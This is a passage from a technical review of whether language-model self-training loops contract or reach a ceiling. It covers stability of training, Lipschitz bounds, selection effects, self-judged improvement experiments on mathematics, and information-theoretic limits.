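This also happens in language models, though researchers disagree about how widely. Cai and colleagues found it common in their runs, but it disappeared when the learning rate was small enough or the batches fell below a critical size. Meterez and colleagues conclude that most language-model training takes place at an edge of stability whatever the batch size. They disagree partly because Cai and colleagues varied only the learning rate in their tests, while Meterez and colleagues also varied the batch size, which exposed a form of instability caused by the randomness of small batches.

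We can infer less from the edge of stability about whole rounds of self-training, because each round contains many steps. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives equations for the path that training follows once the oscillations are averaged out, and these equations accurately predict long training runs in small networks. Two rounds could therefore end close together even though their individual steps do not contract. Learning rates also usually fall towards the end of training, which can move training away from the edge of stability.

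### Sensitivity to inputs, weights and data

Most published results on Lipschitz bounds for neural networks concern the network's Lipschitz constant as a function of its input, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. The theorems about retraining need a different constant.

The best-known negative result is from *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), in which Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Attention is the part of a language model that gives each token a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on products between their representations.

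A case with three tokens shows why. The tokens have the values 0, *R* and −*R*, and every learned multiplier is 1. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If its value moves slightly from 0, it gives more weight to one of the distant tokens than to the other, and its output moves (2*R*² + 1)/3 times as far as its value did. This factor is 67 when *R* is 10 and 6,667 when *R* is 100, and it grows without limit as *R* increases.

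Real models receive bounded inputs because their vocabulary and text length are limited. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the result as a minor limitation in practice. On bounded inputs, attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bounds grow with text length and input size, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

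Developers can also build a small Lipschitz constant into the model. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer in which changing a token moves its output no farther than the token itself moved, provided the rest of the text stays fixed and all inputs are bounded. A tight limit can reduce accuracy. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained 145-million-parameter models on web text. A model with a bound of 10 reached 21.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. They could match the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

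That enormous number is a worst-case bound, calculated by combining bounds for all the model's parts. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so its behaviour was far from the worst case. A bound this loose cannot prove that a loop contracts, but it also doesn't show that the model is actually that sensitive.

Even a perfect bound on how much a model's output changes with its input doesn't limit how much the model changes with its training data. For example, a model that ignores its input and always gives the most common answer in its training data has a Lipschitz constant of 0 as a function of the input. But if the share of "yes" in the data falls from 51 to 49 per cent, retraining changes every answer it gives from "yes" to "no".

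Newhouse and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity to inputs from sensitivity to weights. Sensitivity to weights matters more for retraining, because it affects how much a change in a model's weights changes its output, and therefore the next training set. The two are related, since changing the weights of an early layer changes the inputs to later ones. Neither measures how much the weights change when the training data changes.

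### Selecting rare successes

Keeping only successful attempts can amplify small differences between models, as in the example where a distance of 0.01 became about 0.17. But if two models' attempts are a total variation distance *d* apart, and the more successful model succeeds with probability *p*, then their successful attempts are at most *d*/*p* apart.

To see why, take any set of successful attempts. Suppose the more successful model produces an attempt in this set with probability *x* and the other model with probability *y*. The set makes up a share *x*/*p* of the first model's successes and at least *y*/*p* of the second's, because the second model has a lower success rate. The first share therefore exceeds the second by at most (*x* − *y*)/*p*, which is at most *d*/*p*.

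Suppose one model succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, always by method A. Another succeeds by method A in 1 per cent of its attempts and by method B in another 1 per cent, so its success rate is 2 per cent. The distance between the two models' distributions of attempts is 0.01. Among the successes, the share of A is 100 per cent for the first model and 50 per cent for the second, so the distance is 0.5. Selection has multiplied the distance by 50, which is the most the limit allows.

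If one seventh of the training data in the same loop were fixed rehearsal data, the theorem on buffers would guarantee contraction only if fitting shrank differences to less than about 2.3 per cent of their size. This assumes that any two different records are a distance of 1 apart, which makes Wasserstein distance equal to total variation.

The amplification weakens as success becomes more common. If both models used method A successfully in 50 per cent of attempts, and the second still used B in 1 per cent, the distributions of their successful attempts would be about 0.02 apart, or twice the original distance. A loop might therefore amplify differences at first and contract them later, once the model is good at its task.

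Selection can also remove the differences between two models altogether, if they differ only in how they fail. For example, if every problem has one acceptable answer and the loop keeps only that answer, any two models that solve the same problems equally often produce the same training data. The effect of selection therefore depends on whether the models differ in their successes or in their failures.

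### A test with a coding model

*Success Can Still Fail* tests whether two real self-training runs move closer together. The model, a 7-billion-parameter coding model called Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote programs to clean up files. Under a fixed rule, an attempt succeeded if it removed at least 5 per cent of the disposable files, left the protected files intact and kept the system usable.

The loop had the same form as the one in the theorem about buffers, with a frozen base model and up to three collections in the buffer. Ng and Dodgson compared several training objectives. One gave less weight to tokens that the model found unlikely, and another, the anchored objective, also penalised departures from the frozen model. The anchored objective was the only one whose three runs all lasted ten rounds, and they ended with an average success rate of 92.3 per cent.

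To test for contraction, they paired runs that began with the same data. One run in each pair used the anchored objective throughout. The other began with the unanchored objective and switched to the anchored one in round 3, after which both runs trained the same way. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the two runs' buffers on a scale from 0 to 1. Because each buffer held three collections, a contraction would have to make this distance smaller at round 6 than at round 3, and smaller again at round 9.

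| Pair | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.634 |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.584 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.607 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.590 | 0.628 |

The distance between the states grew in every pair over both intervals. Yet by round 9 the average success rates had become nearly equal, at 85.5 per cent for the runs that switched and 85.8 per cent for those that did not.

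Other comparisons gave mostly the same result. When the switch came in round 6, the distance grew in two pairs and shrank in one over the next three rounds. Runs that used the anchored objective throughout but started from different data also moved apart. Their average distance rose from 0.563 in round 6 to 0.612 in round 9.

Judging by their scripts, runs may settle into different habits. In one run that switched in round 6, the number of distinct final scripts across 200 test items fell from 190 to 22 in a single round, while the number of successes rose from 80 to 187. Its partner was still producing 179 distinct scripts. In another pair, the run that had never switched fell to nine distinct scripts, while its partner still produced 178.

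These results are evidence against contraction, but they do not determine the true contraction factor. The theorem concerns an ideal loop with unlimited samples and fixed proportions of data, whereas the experiment used finite collections, and its data proportions varied with the lengths of the successful records. Even two finite collections from the same model would be some distance apart, because long passages seldom recur exactly.

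Random errors can keep two runs apart even if the underlying loop contracts. With errors of up to *η* per round, each run can stay up to *η*/(1 − *q*) from the fixed point, so two runs can be twice that distance apart. If *q* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.16, the gap could be as large as 0.64, slightly more than the average in round 9. A gap that started below this level could also grow towards it.

Ng and Dodgson propose a more direct test. Researchers would make a small change to one buffer, then continue the changed and unchanged runs under the same objective. If the difference between the runs shrank by more than chance would explain, that would be evidence of contraction. But the tested loop has a reliable rule for success, so the result would not show what happens when a model judges its own work.

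### Repeated paraphrasing and revision

A loop is easier to observe for many rounds if the model stays fixed and only a piece of text changes. The text is then the state, and each round passes it through the same model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked language models to paraphrase sentences and then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two wordings instead of producing many different ones. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

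The researchers measured how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. For English sentences, the average was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama-3-70B. This two-round pattern persisted when they raised the temperature, varied the prompt or switched between models from round to round. When they told the model to avoid its last two versions, it fell into a three-round cycle.

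A contraction cannot have a two-step cycle. If *F* turns text *A* into a different text *B* and *B* back into *A*, the distance between them is the same after each round, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 1. But the observed cycles are only approximate, and a contraction can also alternate while slowly settling. For example, if each round multiplies a number by −0.9, the swings are still about a fifth of their original size after 15 rounds. The experiment is therefore evidence against contraction, but not proof.

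Repeated revision behaves differently. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 improve 50 machine-learning abstracts for ten rounds. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a round that left it unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. The average share of the text that changed fell from about 6 per cent in the first round to 0.03 per cent in the last. At the default temperature, 94 per cent of the abstracts reached a round that left them unchanged.

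The instructions help explain the difference. A paraphrase has to change the wording, so returning the text unchanged can't satisfy the request. The revision prompt told the model to keep sentences that were already optimal and avoid unnecessary changes, which made fixed points much easier to reach.

Settling does not make revision a contraction either. The abstracts settled on different texts because they described different papers and the model had to preserve their content. If the state includes the paper's title, which the model was also given each round, revision is a single map with dozens of fixed points, whereas a contraction has exactly one.

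Both experiments kept the model's weights fixed, so neither shows what repeated retraining would do. The Lipschitz results, which concern sensitivity to inputs, are usually less relevant, but they matter here because the state is a text.

### Weaker forms of contraction

A defender of the contraction argument could claim only that the loop contracts near a good model, not across the whole space. This fits with the greater stability of networks later in training, and the loop would converge if it started in the contracting region and stayed there. But a loop that keeps improving may leave that region, and nothing guarantees that it will enter another contracting region.

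Mofakhami and colleagues measure the distance between predictions instead of weights, which removes the problem of symmetries. But their guarantee for networks of a fixed size is weaker than contraction, and their main experiment used a network with six hidden units, so it offers little evidence about models with billions of parameters. Predictions can also change abruptly with the data, as they did in the experiment with biographies.

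A loop might also contract on average. Suppose each round multiplies the distance between two runs by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. One round of each kind leaves 75 per cent of the distance, so over many rounds the runs almost certainly converge. A few measurements in which the distance grew would not rule this out. Researchers would have to follow many pairs of runs, with the same random choices for both runs in a pair, to establish that a loop contracts on average.

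A loop can stop improving even if none of these conditions holds. A network that violates strong convexity or smoothness might still contract, and a loop that does not contract might still converge, as repeated revision does. It might also cycle, as paraphrasing does, which would limit its capability just as much.

The failure of contraction therefore removes one proof that a loop has a ceiling, without showing that its capability grows.

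## How far do models improve when they judge their own answers?

Language models that train on the answers they judge best usually improve at first, sometimes by more than ten percentage points on mathematics tests. The gains then shrink, and in long runs accuracy often falls. How much a model improves this way depends mainly on how reliably it recognises a good answer at the start, and on whether that ability improves during training.

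### Where the gain comes from

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that a model cannot create new information by training on its own answers. They argue that training instead extracts "hidden knowledge", which the model already contains but cannot easily use when it writes an answer.

Suppose a model begins its answer with the word A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent of the time. The answer can continue in six equally likely ways after A, but in only one way after B. Each answer that begins with A has a probability of 10 per cent, while the answer that begins with B has a probability of 40 per cent. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it starts with A, so it never gives its most probable answer. But if we draw ten answers and keep the most probable one, we get the B answer 99.4 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning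 the model on the answers we keep teaches it to start with B.

Answers can run to hundreds of words, so finding the most probable one may take an impractical amount of computation, even though calculating the probability of any given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues call any training that shifts a model towards the answers it scores highest "sharpening". The score can be the answer's probability or a grade the model gives when asked to judge the answer.

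Sharpening raises accuracy only if a model's high scores go with correct answers and it sometimes produces those answers before sharpening. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This was often more accurate than picking the most likely token at every step. Fine-tuning some of the models on answers chosen this way also improved their performance.

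Probability is not always a useful score, though. When Nakamura and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on its own most predictable text, its test scores did not rise.

### The generation–verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's judgement could help before any training. Their generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers.

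Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 40 right and 20 wrong. Accuracy is 67 per cent among the kept answers and 50 per cent among all answers, so the gap is 17 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and selection would not help.

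Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each answer once. They used several methods of judging, such as asking for a short justification followed by a verdict. The table gives some of their results for four sizes of Qwen-2, a family of open language models.

| Task | Measure | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
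| School mathematics | Accuracy (%) | 26.2 | 48.8 | 76.4 | 81.7 |
| | Gap (points) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Trivia | Accuracy (%) | 6.5 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| | Gap (points) | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Small sudoku puzzles | Accuracy (%) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| | Gap (points) | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Judging their own answers hardly helped the models with trivia, probably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. With sudoku, only the largest model benefited, although checking a finished grid is much easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to check a grid, even when given explicit instructions.

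On school mathematics, the gaps for the two largest models look almost equal, but the 72-billion-parameter model had fewer errors left to remove. As a share of the missing accuracy, averaged over questions, the gap was 0.4 per cent for the smallest model and 4, 16 and 20 per cent for the larger ones, in order of size. This relative gap generally grew with pre-training computation, though not at every step. In the older Qwen-1.5 family, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the 7-billion-parameter model with the same method of judging.

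Song and colleagues repeated the loop with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, training them on school mathematics problems. At every size, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Part of the first gain in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models came from learning the required answer format, not from getting better at mathematics.

Single attempts became more accurate over the rounds, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. Song and colleagues think this was because the model settled on wrong answers to some questions. Two further runs with the 7-billion-parameter model support that explanation. This loss of diversity did not occur when the judge was an answer key, but it did when the judge was the 72-billion-parameter model, because even a stronger judge accepted some wrong answers.

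### Squaring the odds

A simple calculation shows how a self-judged loop can settle without being a contraction. In one of the training objectives that Huang and colleagues analyse, the successor earns a reward for answers that the old model finds probable, and pays a penalty for departing from the old model. If the reward and the penalty have equal weight, the best successor gives each answer a probability proportional to the square of its old probability:

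*p*ₜ₊₁(*y*) ∝ *p*ₜ(*y*) × *p*ₜ(*y*).

One factor comes from the penalty, which keeps the successor close to the old model, and the other from the reward. With two possible answers, this squares the odds, just as sampling at temperature ½ does. If the right answer has probability *p*, its probability after the round is

*F*(*p*) = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

Now suppose each successor becomes the old model for the next round.

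| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer starts at 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.835 | 0.962 | 0.998 |
| Right answer starts at 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Distance between the runs | 0.200 | 0.385 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.997 |

The map has three fixed points, at 0, ½ and 1, whereas a contraction has only one. Its slope is

*F*′(*p*) = 2*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)²,

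which equals 2 at *p* = ½. Near that point, each round roughly doubles the distance between two models. Models that start at 0.49 and 0.51 are at about 0.006 and 0.994 after seven rounds. Yet every run converges, because the slope is zero at 0 and 1.

The loop makes the model's most likely answer to each question even more likely, so its accuracy ceiling is the share of questions on which that answer is right at the start. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 on 70 per cent of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, where a wrong answer is more likely. Accuracy starts at 54 per cent and rises over successive rounds to 58, 63, 68 and then almost 70 per cent, the ceiling. The starting model could already reach 70 per cent by answering each question many times and giving its most common answer. Training lets it reach the same accuracy with one attempt per question.

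Accuracy can also rise and then fall under the same rule. Suppose the right answer starts with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 67.5 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 58.4 | 51.9 | 50.1 |

In the first round, the gain on the easy questions, which start at 0.9, outweighs the loss on the hard ones. After that, accuracy on the easy questions can barely rise, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

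This calculation treats each question separately, but training a network on one question also changes its answers to others. Training on easy questions might reinforce a method that makes the right answer the most common one on some hard questions. Accuracy could then rise above the ceiling set by the starting model's most common answers. Training on wrong answers could also spread errors to other questions and lower accuracy.

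### Equations for the solver and the verifier

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses two differential equations to describe a loop in which a model judges its own answers. The solver's uncertainty, *U*ₛ, is the average of −log *p* over the model's ordinary answers, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each answer. The verifier's uncertainty, *U*ᵥ, is the same average over the answers the model selects as its best. Lower values are meant to indicate higher capability.

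The gap is Δ = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ. With the constants slightly rearranged, the equations are

d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −*ρ*ₛ(Δ − Δ\*) and d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −*ρ*ᵥ(Δ − Δ\*).

The gap between the solver and the verifier drives improvement in both, which stops when the gap has shrunk to Δ\*. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so *ρ*ₛ is larger than *ρ*ᵥ. Sun and colleagues borrowed this form from potential energy in physics rather than deriving it from how neural networks learn.

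Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dΔ/d*t* = −(*ρ*ₛ − *ρ*ᵥ)(Δ − Δ\*),

so the gap approaches Δ\* exponentially. Whenever the gap shrinks by 1, the solver's uncertainty falls by *ρ*ₛ/(*ρ*ₛ − *ρ*ᵥ). Since the gap shrinks by Δ(0) − Δ\* in total, the solver's final uncertainty is

*U*ₛ(∞) = *U*ₛ(0) − (Δ(0) − Δ\*) × *ρ*ₛ/(*ρ*ₛ − *ρ*ᵥ).

This limit depends on the starting point. Suppose *ρ*ₛ is three times *ρ*ᵥ, and Δ\* is 0.1. If a model starts with a solver uncertainty of 1.0 and a verifier uncertainty of 0.6, the gap of 0.4 shrinks by 0.3 to reach Δ\*, and solver uncertainty falls by 0.45, to 0.55. A model that starts at 1.2 and 0.8 has the same gap, so its solver uncertainty also falls by 0.45, to 0.75, and the initial difference of 0.2 between the two solvers never closes.

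A contraction would bring the two models to the same limit, so these equations do not describe a contraction. Each run still approaches its own limit exponentially, as a simple contracting loop would, so an exponential curve from a single run is not evidence that the loop contracts.

The equations also predict, oddly, that a model with a weaker solver and an equally good verifier can finish ahead of the first model, because its larger gap drives more improvement in both roles. If the second model starts with a solver uncertainty of 1.2 and a verifier uncertainty of 0.6, its gap is 0.6 and its solver uncertainty falls to 0.45.

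To test the equations, Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten passes through sets of mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers and graded them. The researchers discarded the answers with low grades and trained the model on the most probable one that remained. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, exponential curves accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in uncertainty.

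Accuracy on the training problems rose considerably:

| Model | Problems | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Competition mathematics | 30.3 | 45.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | School mathematics | 73.4 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Competition mathematics | 36.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | School mathematics | 63.1 | 88.7 |

The good fit is weaker evidence for a ceiling on capability than it appears. Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so it must converge in any run where it keeps falling. Falling uncertainty also doesn't guarantee rising accuracy. The two were strongly correlated in most runs, but not when Phi-3.5-mini trained on competition problems. Under one grading method, that model and Phi-3-mini eventually became less accurate as they became more certain, possibly because they had learned from wrong answers.

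The constants in the equations also depend on the starting model. Sun and colleagues fitted the equations to a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of its earlier training. The coefficient for the solver's speed was about 146 after only general pre-training and basic fine-tuning, but 16 after mathematics training and reinforcement learning as well. Knowing the two uncertainties is therefore not enough to predict where a loop will end.

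### Rewards from majority votes

Majority voting is a common way to train on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that reached this answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with rewards based on the model's confidence. They conclude from their analysis that all these methods sharpen the starting model's preferences. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method. The timing of the fall depended mainly on the starting model, especially on whether its confident answers tended to be right, and much less on the details of training.

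The reward itself gives no warning of the fall, because a unanimous vote for a wrong answer earns every attempt the full reward.

He et al. found that training on small datasets could avoid this collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. The squared-odds calculation doesn't explain this result, because under it the model can only get worse on questions where it favors a wrong answer. Small datasets work for adapting a model to a particular set of problems, but they don't let it keep improving indefinitely.

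He et al. also tested self-verification, which rewards answers that pass a check and relies on some answers being easier to check than to find. It produced sustained improvement without the collapse they saw with voting and confidence, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. One possible reason is that repeating a wrong answer makes it more popular but no more likely to pass a sound check.

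### Fifteen rounds on one model

Wang and colleagues, who introduced learnable information gain, tested six self-training methods for 15 rounds each on competition mathematics problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. In one of the methods, R-Zero, a questioner writes problems and a solver answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct, and the questioner earns the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match it.

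| Loop | Best accuracy (%) | Round of best accuracy | Accuracy after 15 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, a basic loop with true answers | 43.0 | 4 | 28.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 | 9 | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse, which aims for more varied problems | 49.9 | 8 | 45.5 |

The other three methods reached their best accuracy between rounds 7 and 9, then lost between 6.7 and 10.1 points by round 15.

Wang and colleagues' best-known result comes from their Vanilla run, in which information gain reached zero in round 3 and accuracy peaked in round 4. This run checked answers against the true ones, so it was not a self-judged loop. The result is easy to misread because they also call the run R-Zero when they introduce it. R-Zero with majority voting kept improving until round 9. In all six loops, information gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

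The Vanilla run also shows that true answers do not always prevent a decline. Between rounds 4 and 15, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right fell from 75 to 56 per cent, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. An answer key did prevent a loss of diversity in the shorter experiment by Song and colleagues.

Part of the explanation may be how the model generated its training data. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and cut off the least likely tokens, which they note favours solutions that are already common. With two possible tokens, this temperature raises the odds to the power 1.43, making the likelier token even more likely. Repeating the loop can therefore make common solutions more common and lose rare correct ones, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

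R-Zero keeps problems on which about half the solver's answers agree, because these should be neither too easy nor too hard. But a vote with only half the answers behind it is less reliable than a nearly unanimous one. In the squared-odds calculation, small differences also grow fastest near one half. The problems with the most room for improvement may therefore be the most likely to push the solver in the wrong direction.

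Stopping early avoids most of the decline. Wang and colleagues built a version of the loop that gives more weight to unfamiliar data and stops once information gain has stayed low for two rounds. The model still judges its own answers, by majority vote. On seven mathematics tests, the method raised the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.3 to 58.9. These gains are large for a loop with no outside answers, but the method has to stop the loop to keep them.

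### Adding outside data

After the loop had stopped, Wang and colleagues continued training the smaller model on problems from public mathematics collections, choosing ones that differed from the latest training data and resembled those the model got wrong. They left out the collections' answers, so the model still wrote and judged its own. The average score rose by another 2.1 points, to 55.7 per cent. New questions alone were therefore enough to restart some improvement.

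Sun and colleagues replaced some of the answers a model had selected with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On competition problems, accuracy was higher than with self-training alone, by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On school problems, it was 0.1 points higher for Phi-4-mini and 0.8 points lower for Llama.

The timing of the outside answers mattered little, as Sun and colleagues' equations predict. They added the answers in the first pass, in the eighth, or evenly throughout, and the final accuracies differed by at most 2.2 points. This suggests that a self-judged loop that has nearly stopped improving can still benefit from outside answers, provided they are better than the ones it would have selected.

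### Larger models and better methods

Small models that level off after a few rounds do not show where larger ones would stop. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters stopped gaining from their own judgments after about the same number of rounds. But the larger models could generally correct a greater share of their errors, and only the largest could improve on sudoku. Larger models may therefore improve more in total, but over about the same number of rounds. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the experiments on repeated self-judging used a model as capable as the strongest ones today.

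Wang and colleagues' results with more recent models show no trend with model size. Their loop removed about 19 per cent of the missing accuracy for both the 4-billion- and the 8-billion-parameter model. Two sizes that differ only by a factor of two are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

The training method makes a clear difference even when the model stays the same. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best accuracy ranged from 43 to 50 per cent across the six loops. Better judging can also help. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three different kinds of self-check, the gap for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model on school mathematics rose to 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. Changing the model, the judge or the training method can therefore change where improvement levels off.

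The number of rounds is a poor basis for comparison because a round can be any size. Song and colleagues took 2,000 training steps per round, while Sun and colleagues counted passes through a fixed set of problems. A loop that peaks in round 9 may not have trained longer than one that peaks in round 3.

It would be more informative to compare each loop's best accuracy with the majority-vote accuracy of its starting model. If the two were about equal, training would only have taught the model to give in one attempt the answers it could already reach by majority vote. If the loop did better, the model's judgement must have improved during training, or what it learned on some problems must have helped with others. If that margin grew with model size, experiments on small models would underestimate how much improvement is possible in larger ones.

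## Do information theory and computability theory set a ceiling?

A closed loop cannot learn facts about the world that its starting state does not determine, and it cannot solve problems that no program can solve. Both limits hold whether or not the loop contracts. They still leave plenty of room for improvement, because a system may be far from fully using what it starts with.

### An unseen coin toss

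Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an unknown fact *X* and the data *D* that a system holds,

*I*(*X*; *D*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *D*),

where *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X* and *H*(*X* | *D*) is the average entropy that remains after seeing *D*. If the system's output *Y* depends on *X* only through *D*, the data-processing inequality states that

*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*).

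Suppose a system has to guess the result, *X*, of a fair coin toss in another room. The entropy of *X* is 1 bit. If the system has no data about the toss, the mutual information is 0, and its guess is right half the time however long it computes. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves a version of this without probabilities. If two situations look identical to a system but have different right answers, any fixed rule gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in at least one. Unlimited computing power would not fix this, but the system could answer correctly if a truthful message told it which situation it was in.

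Now suppose a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time reports the result. The report carries 0.278 bits about the toss, and the system can do no better than repeat it. If the system copies the report but reverses one copy in ten, a copy is right 74 per cent of the time and carries 0.173 bits. Rewriting the report a thousand times cannot raise the information above 0.278 bits. Two more independent and equally reliable witnesses could, and a majority vote among the three would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

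The proof splits the information that *D* and *Y* jointly carry about *X* in two ways:

*I*(*X*; *D*, *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *D*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Y*).

To anyone who has *D*, *Y* reveals nothing more about *X*, so *I*(*X*; *Y* | *D*) is zero. Therefore

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *D*) − *I*(*X*; *D* | *Y*).

The last term is never negative. It is the information that processing has lost, which is 0.105 bits for the garbled report.

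Applying the inequality to each round of a closed loop gives the result from *When Updating Stops Being Learning*: *I*(*X*; *s*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *s*ₜ). This limits what the loop can learn about questions its starting data don't settle, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run or the preferences of a person it has no data on.

The inequality does not limit how well a system uses its data. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, points out that processing can reduce noise and make calculations tractable. Anything that follows from the data counts as information the system already has, even if working it out takes a huge amount of computation. The billionth digit of π has zero entropy in this sense, because the definition of π determines it.

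### Information-closed and information-open training

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, use the inequality to explain why training on synthetic data sometimes helps and sometimes does harm. They call a loop information-closed if each model's training data come only from the previous model and internal randomness. A loop is information-open if an external signal *S* also shapes the training and carries information about the task that the training data lack. If *Z*ₜ is the model after *t* rounds, an open loop satisfies

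*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ).

The last term is the most that the signal can teach the model in that round.

Li and colleagues count fixed proof checkers and frozen judges as external signals, so some of the loops they call open receive no new information after they start. The inequality still gives those loops a limit. If *S* never changes, every later model depends on *X* only through *Z*₀ and *S*, and therefore

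*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*₀) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*₀)

for every *t*. For example, if a frozen judge carries 1,000 bits about people's preferences that the model lacks, the model can gain at most 1,000 bits about them from the judge, however many rounds the loop runs.

Li and colleagues also describe collapse as the predicted outcome of an information-closed loop. Collapse does not follow from the inequality alone, which allows the information to stay the same, as it would if the loop kept its original data on disk. The prediction depends on their additional observation that finite samples and imperfect training usually lose some information in each round.

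They give an example from their own work, in which a judge model had to infer a user's requirements from a conversation and decide whether responses met them. When they trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts, it accepted fewer and fewer of the same responses, until it rejected nearly all of them. The judge drifted without outside correction, but the inequality does not predict the direction of the drift, since it is equally consistent with a judge that comes to accept everything.

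The inequality also does not rule out the gains that self-judged loops make on mathematics tests, because the answers follow from the questions and the rules of mathematics.

### The log *t* bound

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single object, such as a program, without treating it as a random draw. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a set of online notes, explains that a program can print this string using only a short loop and the number of repetitions, which takes about 20 bits to write.

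The same reasoning applies to a deterministic closed loop. Anyone who has the starting state, the update map and the number *t* can reproduce the state after *t* rounds, so

*K*(*s*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*s*₀, *F*) + log₂ *t* + overhead.

The overhead covers the instruction to repeat the update and a few bits to mark where the number *t* ends. After a million rounds, *t* takes about 20 bits, or 28 in a standard code that marks its end. After a billion rounds, it takes about 30 bits before overhead. The state may be far larger than it was at the start, but its shortest description is only slightly longer than the starting system's.

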